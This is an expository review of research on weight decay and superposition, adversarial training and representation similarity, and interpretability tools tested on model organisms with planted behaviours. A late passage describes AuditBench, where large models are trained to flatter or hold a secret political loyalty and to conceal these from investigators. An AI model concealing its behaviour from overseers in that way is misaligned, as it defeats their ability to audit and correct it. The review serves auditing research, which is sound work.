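Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control superposition in a toy model. The model had to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Some features were common and others rare. In one set of runs, the tenth most common feature appeared a tenth as often as the most common, and the hundredth a hundredth as often.

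Each feature in this model has its own weight vector, and the vector's length shows how well the model represents the feature. Nearly all the lengths ended up close to either 0, meaning the feature was missing, or 1, meaning it was stored. Liu and colleagues measured the share of features whose vectors were longer than one half. With strong weight decay, this share was roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so a model with 100 dimensions stored about 100 of the 1,000 features, the most common ones. As they reduced the decay, the model stored more of the rare features, until it represented nearly all the features with some overlap between their vectors.

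However, they also test values of γ below zero, where engineers who lower the decay in a real network normally stop. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights, but a negative γ pulls each feature's list toward a length of 1. Their main examples of strong superposition use γ = −1, and those of weak superposition use γ = 0.1.

Performance wasn't constant in this experiment either. Among models with the same number of dimensions, those with more superposition had a lower loss. When decay was strong, almost all of the loss came from features that the model had failed to store. If p_i is now the probability that feature i appears in an input, the loss was close to

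(4/3) · Σ p_i, summed over the missing features

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature when it is present. So here weight decay didn't just rearrange a fixed set of features. It removed some, and the model performed worse without them.

Weight decay may matter less for superposition in large language models. Liu and colleagues examined open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). They treated each token as a feature and studied the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens. All four families showed strong superposition without special training to make the weights grow.

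One possible reason is that the models have different losses. The toy model can ignore a rare feature by setting its weights to zero. A language model has to give a low score to every token that doesn't come next, and nonzero weights help with that even for rare tokens. Liu and colleagues still expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models, and they suggest that using less of it might improve these models. But they didn't test this by training language models with different amounts of decay. Their analysis also covers only the output matrix, not the features in the middle layers, which interpretability researchers usually study.

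### When less decay gives cleaner neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a case where weight decay made networks harder to interpret. The toy model of Liu and colleagues might suggest the opposite, because more superposition usually makes neurons harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks to recover 512 features compressed into 64 numbers, using a hidden layer that often had 1,024 neurons. They counted the *monosemantic* neurons, which respond to only one feature.

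On the simplest version of the task, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one such neuron. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Every batch contained new samples, so the equal loss also means equal performance on unseen data. This is clear evidence that a routine training choice can change how a network stores features without affecting its performance, although the choice here was learning rate, not dropout or weight decay.

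Weight decay made a difference on a harder task, in which the network had to recover the absolute difference between two sets of features. Less decay produced more monosemantic neurons. The decay acted on the *biases*, the constants added to each neuron's input. A negative bias keeps a neuron from activating unless its input is strong, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at negative values and used a little decay to bring them slowly toward zero, because otherwise no neuron would activate and training would stall. They think the harder task takes longer to learn and that faster decay moves the biases out of the useful range too soon. On this task, the more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss.

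This doesn't contradict the finding that less decay increases superposition. Jermyn and colleagues applied decay to biases, while Liu and colleagues applied it to the weights that store the features. The hidden layer in Jermyn and colleagues' model also had twice as many neurons as features, so each feature could have its own neuron, while Liu and colleagues' model had at least ten features for every dimension. The effect of weight decay on interpretability therefore seems to depend on which parameters it shrinks and on how many features the layer has to store relative to its size.

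### Weight decay and sparse autoencoders

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) used images instead of artificial features. It trained 64 small vision transformers to recognize traffic signs, with different training settings, and then applied SAEs to the trained networks. Weight decay influenced the SAEs' behaviour more than any other setting did. This weight decay was applied to the transformers, whereas Jedryszek and Crook applied their penalty to the SAE itself.

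In another set of networks that differed only in weight decay, the change was abrupt. With decay below about 0.01, the SAE reused the same few dictionary items for different images, while above that level it used a diverse set. Across the 64 networks, SAEs with more monosemantic items and fewer items that never activate also tended to preserve more of the network's performance in deep layers. The test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the network's predictions become.

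Networks trained with little weight decay may have fewer distinct features. They may instead have just as many, but with a few directions that have grown so large that the SAE uses most of its capacity on them. A third possibility, in line with the toy model of Liu and colleagues, is that weak decay allows more features to overlap, which makes them harder for an SAE to separate. The SAE gives a fair picture of a simpler network in the first case, but misses features in the other two. Linear probes for properties of the signs, such as shape or colour, could help to distinguish these explanations.

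If the networks below the threshold were also worse at recognizing signs, a poor dictionary might be a symptom of poor learning. If they were as accurate as the others, interpretability researchers couldn't tell from test accuracy that an SAE would work badly.

The value of 0.01 probably doesn't carry over to other models. The same setting shrinks the weights more when the learning rate is higher or training lasts longer. Traffic signs also have only a few standard shapes and colours, so a network may need far fewer features for them than for ImageNet.

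Some evidence from larger models suggests that the network under study affects SAE quality more than the details of the SAE do. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five pretrained vision transformers, using the same ImageNet images. Most of the variation in SAE quality came from the choice of transformer. But pretrained transformers can differ in their data, objective and regularization all at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay. That would take several ImageNet-scale networks that differ only in weight decay and have similar accuracy, with more than one seed for both the networks and the SAEs.

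## Does training against adversarial attacks make networks more alike?

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly, although the right answer is still the same. For a photograph x and a classifier f, it is an image x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the change to the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed. Many studies measure the size of δ as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, ε = 3 then allows a typical change of about 0.008 per value, or two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

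*Adversarial training* trains the network on such images. Its objective is

min over θ of Σ max L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i), with every ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and y_i for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, to find the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the usual task of training, but on the altered images. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. This takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε. Sharpness-aware minimization has a similar structure, but it alters the weights instead of the image.

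Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so it isn't an accuracy-boosting trick, but it has the strongest reported effect of any form of regularization on how similar networks become. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, but only 26.0 per cent after an attack with ε = 0.25. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 raised accuracy under attack to 67.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 74.1 per cent. Training with ε = 3 lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 62.8 per cent.

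### The claim that robust networks converge

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) report that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust to attack. They conclude that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations.

In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) first had to deal with the problem that CKA can't tell apart features that occur together, as with the cow and grass detectors described earlier. The paper gives the example of one network that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails.

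Their solution, *image inversion*, makes images that contain only the features a given network uses. It starts with a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from another class, such as a toucan. An algorithm adjusts the toucan's pixels step by step until the network's last hidden layer represents the two images almost identically. If the network uses only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear-detecting network doesn't respond to this image, so the similarity score falls.

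Nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary photographs, but were much less similar on inverted ones. Jones reports that making a network more robust through adversarial training increased its similarity to every other architecture, whether or not the other network was robust. The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric, perhaps because ordinary networks respond to the features that robust networks use but also have others of their own. In *Uncovering Universal Features*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already suggested that one slightly robust network might help explain every ordinary network trained on the same kind of data.

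Some of this increase probably follows from robustness itself. Inverted images from an ordinary network look almost identical to the seed image, as examples from Klabunde and colleagues show. An almost invisible change can give the toucan image a cat's representation, much as in an adversarial example, and another network may still respond to it as a toucan. A robust network resists such changes, so its inverted images have to contain visible parts of a cat, which other networks can also detect. The result still means that robust networks rely on features that other architectures respond to. But low similarity between ordinary networks on inverted images may mostly reflect that they are vulnerable to different tiny changes.

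### Similar representations, different answers

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to seven architectures, three datasets and four similarity measures. They always compared networks trained with the same ε. This tests whether adversarial training makes the outcome more predictable, but not whether it leads to different features than ordinary training does.

On the full ImageNet dataset, the networks' last hidden layers became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased, so the result doesn't depend on CKA's particular weaknesses. But the networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less.

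The trend in representations also failed to carry over to two other datasets. On ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only Jaccard similarity, which compares nearest neighbours, had a significant correlation with robustness. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. (The levels aren't comparable with those of the original study, because Klabunde and colleagues report altering each seed image in three steps, while Jones's code uses 2,000 by default.)

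The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect uneven training. The seven networks' accuracies ranged from 81.5 to 94.2 per cent without adversarial training, and from 57.5 to 86.1 per cent at ε = 1. Networks with such different accuracies might have different representations for that reason alone. In the 100-class subset, similarity was already high without adversarial training, so it had less room to rise.

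Networks can have similar representations and still disagree because their output layers can weight the same features differently. Suppose two networks represent a photograph identically, with a value of 1.0 for "pointed ears" and 0.9 for "grey fur". In the first network, ears count toward "husky" and fur toward "wolf", each with a weight of 1, so it answers "husky". The second network differs only in giving fur a weight of 1.2, raising the "wolf" score to 1.08, so it answers "wolf". If the two networks represent every image identically, their CKA is 1, however often they disagree.

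To check whether the output layers were responsible, Klabunde and colleagues first compared the representations themselves. On three of the four measures, pairs of the most robust ImageNet networks had slightly more similar representations of images they disagreed on than of images they agreed on. The fourth measure, Jaccard similarity, was lower for the images they disagreed on, but the difference was less than one of the ten nearest neighbours.

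Klabunde and colleagues then replaced each robust network's output layer with a new linear one and trained it on ordinary images. The new layers agreed with each other more often than the original output layers of either robust or ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18. This happened even though the new layers were less accurate than the ones they replaced, which would normally lower agreement. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers become similar only late in training, leaving the original output layers too little time to converge. But they don't report retraining the output layers of ordinary networks in the same way, so some of the increase in agreement may come from the retraining.

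Lower accuracy probably explains part of the original drop in agreement. If two networks made errors independently, both would be right on about 57 per cent of images when each was 75.8 per cent accurate, but on only 39 per cent when each was 62.8 per cent accurate. Klabunde and colleagues show that the robust networks could have agreed much more than they did without any change in accuracy. But they also found that agreement rose relative to the lowest and highest values possible at those accuracies. They give this rise less weight because the lowest value is unrealistic. Robust networks therefore clearly don't converge on the same answers, but it is less clear that robustness makes them disagree more than their lower accuracy alone would.

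A high similarity score between two hidden layers therefore can't replace a comparison of outputs, though it may still describe the hidden layers accurately. The twin-training experiments showed the opposite pattern, with outputs that matched more closely than the last hidden layers.

### Why robustness was expected to reduce superposition

Adversarial training could also change how many features a network stores. Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks would have to do without superposition and represent fewer features. This would explain both their lower accuracy and the common impression that they are easier to interpret.

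The prediction rests on interference between overlapping features. Suppose a "dog" feature overlaps with 50 others, and each adds a tenth of its own activation to the network's reading for "dog". A natural photograph activates only two or three of them, so the error is small. An attacker who raises all 50 by only 0.2 each adds 1.0 to the reading.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks with fewer dimensions than classes. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features and compared it with the attacks that projected gradient descent found. The two had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks on one network also fooled a second more often when the two arranged their features similarly, with success rates rising from 5 to 98 per cent. Superposition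 was enough to make these networks vulnerable, but they stress that networks can be vulnerable without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in the opposite direction. In their toy models, which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of model to find which features disappear. In one experiment, 30 features were strong and 70 were weak. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at every sparsity level tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

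This clean result depends heavily on the experimental design. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's size depended on the average size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attack was about five times as large as a typical weak feature, so it could easily erase one or create a false one. Elimadi also limited the experiments to sparsity levels where adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training. The experiments show how robustness can reduce superposition, but not that it usually does.

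Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of ImageNet ResNet-18s with different levels of robustness. With the same number of active dictionary items, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

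### Feature counts can rise or fall

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction more widely, using their entropy-based count of effective features. They trained small networks on two sets of simple images, MNIST and the harder Fashion-MNIST, using between two and ten classes. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced the count in some cases and raised it in others.

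| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, middle layers | Little change |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, early layers | Fewer, but with a smaller drop |
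| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, late layers | No increase |

Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the task's difficulty with the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one that is short of capacity has to drop features that attacks exploit. Single-layer networks with eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even on tasks with ten classes. Dropout also reduced the number of features most in narrow networks.

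This could reconcile the results with those of Gorton and Lewis. A ResNet-18 may be short of space on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but have plenty on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. Testing this would require applying the same measure to both datasets. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the layers differ because tiny pixel changes can easily disturb the simple features in early layers, while late layers represent more meaningful properties and can safely add more of them.

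Some results don't fit the explanation. With three classes, weak adversarial training raised the feature count, but stronger training lowered it below its starting level. Some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. The count also rises when the same features become more equal in strength, so a fourfold increase doesn't necessarily mean four times as many features. The evidence is still strong enough to reject the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, at least by this measure.

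### Robust classifiers and diffusion models

Another way to test whether robust networks converge is to compare them with networks trained for a different purpose. A *diffusion model* learns to generate images by removing noise from corrupted ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared a diffusion model with robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public benchmark. The more robust classifiers had representations somewhat more like the diffusion model's, but the correlation was weak. Many of the best classifiers had also trained on images from diffusion models, which could explain the similarity without any general convergence.

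Huang and colleagues then added a loss term to adversarial training that pulls the classifier's representation toward the diffusion model's. On CIFAR-10, without generated images, this raised one network's accuracy from 84.6 to 89.2 per cent on ordinary images and from 55.3 to 57.7 per cent under attack. On ImageNet, where training also used generated images, another network's accuracy rose from 74.4 to 76.3 per cent on ordinary images and from 54.3 to 56.4 per cent under attack.

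Some good representations failed as targets. When Huang and colleagues used features from DINOv3, CLIP or a masked autoencoder, three other general-purpose image models, training collapsed within a few epochs, even with a much weaker pull toward the target. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robust classifiers are approaching one representation that all capable vision models share. They suspect that diffusion models are suitable because these models learn from noisy images. But using features from an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images didn't help, so learning to generate images seems to matter too.

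Their experiments also make SAE reconstruction error a doubtful substitute for a count of features. They counted how many principal components of the last hidden layer a CIFAR-10 classifier needed to keep 99 per cent of its accuracy. It needed 14 with adversarial training alone, 11 with generated images added, and 42 with the diffusion target added instead. Both additions made the activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct, so a lower reconstruction error can accompany either a narrower or a broader representation.

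Another measure of diversity is how evenly the representations of different images spread out. Adversarial training reduced it on CIFAR-10. This could be consistent with the extra features that Bereska and colleagues found in late layers, because a network could store more features and still represent images closer together if the new features are weak or active together.

### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

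Many researchers believe that adversarial training makes networks more alike, partly because pictures of what influences a robust network's answers look more sensible to people. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) measured the quality of such pictures in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*. These pictures, called attribution maps, mark the pixels that most affected an answer. A good map should change little when the image changes slightly (stability), mark pixels whose removal changes the network's answer (faithfulness), and mark few pixels (simplicity).

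The experiments used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and two architectures. Lower is better for sensitivity, and higher is better for sparseness and the two faithfulness scores.

| Network | Training | Sensitivity | Faithfulness (correlation) | Faithfulness (estimate) | Sparseness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10 | Ordinary | 0.0233 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.59 | 97 |
| PreResNet10 | Adversarial | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 79 |
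| VGG19 | Ordinary | 0.635 | −0.02 | −0.18 | 0.64 | 96 |
| VGG19 | Adversarial | 0.060 | −0.03 | −0.22 | 0.69 | 94 |

Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust networks have more faithful explanations, but for adversarial training, only the PreResNet10 results support this. The robust VGG19's explanation maps were more stable and slightly simpler than the ordinary network's, but no more faithful. VGG19 was trained against weaker attacks, which may be why it changed less. The gain in stability is unsurprising, since adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the image. People can find a stable, simple map convincing even if it misrepresents how the network reached its answer.

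Attribution maps also reveal little about the features inside a network. If robust networks were easier to interpret because they had fewer features, they should lose that advantage wherever adversarial training adds features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the advantage might instead come from replacing obscure shortcuts with features that make more sense to people, but they didn't measure interpretability. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, found that distant layers resemble each other more in robust networks, which might make it harder to assign a distinct role to each layer.

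Attribution maps can also improve without adversarial training. Moshe and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on how strongly neurons respond to random noise in the image. On PreResNet10, the penalty gave more faithful maps than adversarial training, with scores of 0.22 and 0.46 respectively. It also gave higher accuracy, at 90 per cent compared with 79 per cent.

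## Do interpretability tools work equally well on models trained differently?

In experiments by Moshe and colleagues, attribution maps were more faithful for some training methods than for others. Other interpretability tools could depend on training too, but testing this requires models for which researchers already know what a tool should find. Researchers usually build such models, called *model organisms*, by deliberately training them to show a known behaviour, such as recommending Italian dishes whenever someone asks about food. They then check whether a tool can uncover that behaviour.

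An interpretability tool that can find a behaviour researchers planted in a model should also be useful for finding behaviours nobody planted, unless the training that planted the behaviour also made it unusually easy to find.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms come from *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on text about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this leaves a strong trace. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 web texts, recorded a middle layer's activations on the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position.

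The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the average difference in activations revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One model had been fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. When Minder and colleagues added the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even though it could ask 50 questions instead of five.

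Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts in all three models they tested, so the constant signal had helped there. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of the three, so the signal had made those two models worse at predicting such text.

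Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into narrow fine-tuning also weakened the trace, even with one unrelated text for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level needed to identify the subject. However, models trained on the mix also learned the false facts less strongly, especially one Llama model, which might partly explain why a tool would find less in them.

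### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by comparing models that show the same behaviour about equally often but learned it in different ways. They planted three harmless behaviours:

- stating false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F;
- favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food;
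- mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

They used two base models of about one billion parameters, OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma 3. Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model on one of three kinds of data:

- *Transcripts* are conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and the model learns to imitate them.
- *Documents* are invented texts, such as news articles, that convey the behaviour indirectly.
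- *Preference pairs* give two answers to the same prompt, only one of which shows the behaviour. The loss, called direct preference optimization (DPO), makes that answer more likely relative to the other.

Szablewski and colleagues used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh method, *integrated* training, they took a version of OLMo from before its preference training and repeated that stage with under 2.5 per cent of its roughly 380,000 pairs changed or added to show the behaviour. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise during a model's normal development. For Gemma, they had to approximate this method by adding a new preference stage, based on OLMo's data, to the finished model.

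This produced 61 models, including some that repeat a method with reshuffled or regenerated data. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students on text written by the model organisms, without the loss that matches a teacher's output probabilities. They paired Gemma teachers with OLMo students and vice versa, because a student with the same base as its teacher can pick up the teacher's preferences even from unrelated text.

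A tool may find a behaviour more easily just because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models in each group showed their behaviour at similar rates on relevant prompts. For OLMo, these rates were 23 to 31 per cent for the cake facts, 9 to 15 per cent for Italian food and 75 to 81 per cent for submarines. The original model's rates were 3, 3 and 21 per cent.

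They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and that an AI investigator couldn't guess it from the model's answers to those prompts. The investigator could guess it for OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the main results leave out all the document-trained submarine models.

### Four tools for finding a behaviour

The main experiments applied four tools to the difference in activations between each model organism and an earlier version of the same model.

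- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words.
- *Activation steering* adds the average difference to a model's activations while it writes, and an AI investigator looks for a pattern in the resulting text.
- The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to activations from an earlier layer, which turns them into scores for possible next tokens.
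- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for how later layers usually transform the activations.

The correction, called the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). If h is a layer's activation vector and W is the output matrix, the logit lens computes Wh, leaving aside a rescaling step. The Jacobian lens computes WJh, where J describes how much, on average over many texts, a small change in each of the layer's activations changes the final layer's activations.

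Activation oracles had done well on earlier model organisms. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best previous tool that examined a model's internals.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may just be reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. This is unlikely to explain the oracle's successes in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, because it received activations from prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. Reconstructing such a prompt wouldn't reveal a planted preference for Italian food.

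### Different scores for the same behaviour

The logit lens results for OLMo depend heavily on the training method. The table gives the average probability the lens assigned to words related to each behaviour, using the best of three layers.

| Training method | Cake facts (%) | Italian food (%) | Submarines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
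| Preference pairs alone | 0.07 | 0.9 | 20.8 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 16.2 |
| Transcripts alone | 0.04 | 0.1 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.1 | Left out |
| Documents alone | 2.4 | 0.04 | Left out |

The submarine scores range from 3.4 to 68.7 per cent, although all five models mention submarines about equally often when the subject is military. The ranking also changes with the behaviour. Transcripts alone gave by far the highest score for submarines but one of the lowest for cake facts, where documents gave the highest.

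Many of the low scores are no better than noise. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise by scoring models for a behaviour they hadn't learned. The integrated model's 2.4 per cent for Italian food is the highest score in its column, but it comes from a middle layer where no Italian food model exceeded the noise.

The high submarine scores come from the last layer, where the logit lens mostly shows which words the model has become more likely to output, so they are weaker evidence about the model's internal features than scores from a middle layer would be. The models mention submarines at matching rates on military prompts, but the lens used a general set of conversations, where those rates may differ slightly.

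With activation oracles and steering, integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for essentially every behaviour and base model. The other methods rarely kept their ranking across behaviours, and the ranking sometimes changed with the base model. For example, the rankings on OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but quite different for cake facts.

Even the source of the training examples affected the scores. Szablewski and colleagues retrained several submarine models on newly generated examples instead of adapted existing ones, again matching the behaviour rate. The new models generally scored lower with the logit lens and steering.

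### Data order and unrelated text

Chance in training could also produce differences like these. Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo cake model with three different orderings of its data, and almost all the methods' scores hardly changed. For the few exceptions, scores still varied much less across orderings than they did between methods.

But they repeated only the cake models, on which the tools generally scored poorly. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so the submarine models might have shown a larger effect. All the runs also started from the same pretrained weights, and reshuffling the fine-tuning data is a much smaller change than training a model from a new seed.

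Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect on the activation oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it essentially unchanged in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady weakening, even though both studies tried equal amounts of relevant and unrelated text.

One likely reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate constant, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant texts constant and let the behaviour weaken. The OLMo cake model trained on mixed preference pairs needed about 13,500 examples to reach its target rate, compared with 2,700 for the unmixed version. The two studies also used different training methods and scoring, so this may not be the only reason. About 36 per cent of the unrelated data for the preference and transcript models consisted of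 duplicates, so it was less varied than intended.

### The advantage of a reference model

All these scores depend on having an earlier version of the model for comparison. For the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens gave related words 68.7 per cent of the probability when applied to the difference in activations between the two versions, but about 0.001 per cent when applied to the finished model's own activations at the same layer.

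Activation oracles also did better with a reference model. For Italian food, they showed large differences between training methods when given a reference model and almost none without it. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on what the researcher compares the model with. Developers may have earlier versions of their own models, but outside researchers often don't. If a behaviour arose gradually, there is also no earlier version that is a natural reference.

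Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Gemma models. Only one of 12 models scored above the noise on unrelated prompts. Weight decay can affect how well SAEs work, but these scores were too noisy to compare training methods.

### Why distilled students are harder to read

The students showed their behaviours about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles were much less successful on the students. The table gives the average share of judgments in which an AI investigator correctly identified the behaviour from the oracle's descriptions.

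| Models | Oracle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 |
| Directly trained, integrated method only | 10.8 |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9 |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7 |
| Students of preference-trained teachers, including integrated | 5.6 |

For every behaviour and both base models, average accuracy was 5 to 55 points lower for students. Szablewski and colleagues tested a smaller set of students with the other three tools and found similar trends.

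They suggest that direct fine-tuning leaves a stylistic trace. Invented documents and edited conversations don't read like the model's normal output, so training on them also changes its style, and a tool may detect that change. A student learns from answers that show the behaviour in the teacher's ordinary style. The low scores for students of preference-trained teachers fit this idea. In most preference training, the two answers differ in little besides the behaviour, so the teacher is less likely to pick up an odd style and pass it on.

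Minder and colleagues give a different explanation, which depends on subject matter. Half of the students trained only on answers to prompts about their behaviour's subject, such as food. If a shared subject were enough to leave a clear trace, these students should have been easy to read. Their low scores suggest that something else in the training text matters too.

Besides style, the frequency of the planted behaviour in the training data could matter. Transcripts show the behaviour in nearly every example, whereas a teacher that favours Italian food in 12 per cent of its answers gives its student far fewer examples of it. The student also learns to write like a different base model, which could add many unrelated changes to its activations and hide the planted behaviour among them. Every student had a different base from its teacher, so the experiments can't separate this effect from that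 of distillation itself.

Another set of students counts against the stylistic explanation. Their teachers were not fine-tuned and showed the behaviour only because their instructions described it, so they had no fine-tuning style to pass on. Activation oracles still did particularly well on these students. Szablewski and colleagues caution that some of the students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary answers. Rewriting the transcripts in the base model's own style, keeping the behaviour in every example, and training on them directly would test the explanation.

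### Evidence from a larger model

Models with one billion parameters may be too small to show the more complex behaviours, such as deception, that motivate this research. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 70 times as large. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret political loyalty, by training on either documents or transcripts. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by imitating answers that hid it or with a stronger method that also penalized confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

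An AI investigator used various tools to try to identify each behaviour. Averaged over the tools, its success rate was 51.3 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 22.2 per cent on transcript-trained models with the stronger kind.

The same tools could help with some models and hurt with others. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, tools that examine or alter the model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 4 points on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that false leads from a tool can distract the investigator, so a lower success rate doesn't always mean the tool found no useful evidence.

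They didn't match the strength of each behaviour across models, so some models may have been harder to investigate because their behaviour was weaker. Concealment training also changes what a model reveals in conversation, which affects the investigator whatever tool it uses. The results are therefore less clear evidence about internal features than those of Szablewski and colleagues, but they show that the problem isn't limited to very small models.

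### Image explanations that highlight the background

Training can also reverse what an interpretability tool shows. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and represent each patch as a token. An extra *class token* gathers information from the patches, and in most of these classifiers the output layer uses only that token.

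*Patch decoding*, the image version of the logit lens, applies the output layer to the patch tokens as well. For a photograph of an elephant, it gives each patch an "elephant" score, and the scores form a map. Researchers usually expect high scores on the elephant and low scores elsewhere.

Schaffer and colleagues compared the average score of the patches showing the object with the average score of the background patches. They called a model *aligned* if the object patches scored higher in at least two-thirds of images, and *inverted* if they scored higher in fewer than a third. Models in between had no reliable pattern. The table shows some of the image classifiers they tested.

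| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Images where the object scores higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary optimizer | 91.9 | 98.7 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware minimization | 92.4 | 6.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| DeiT-S/16, a smaller version | 90.6 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6 | 63.5 |

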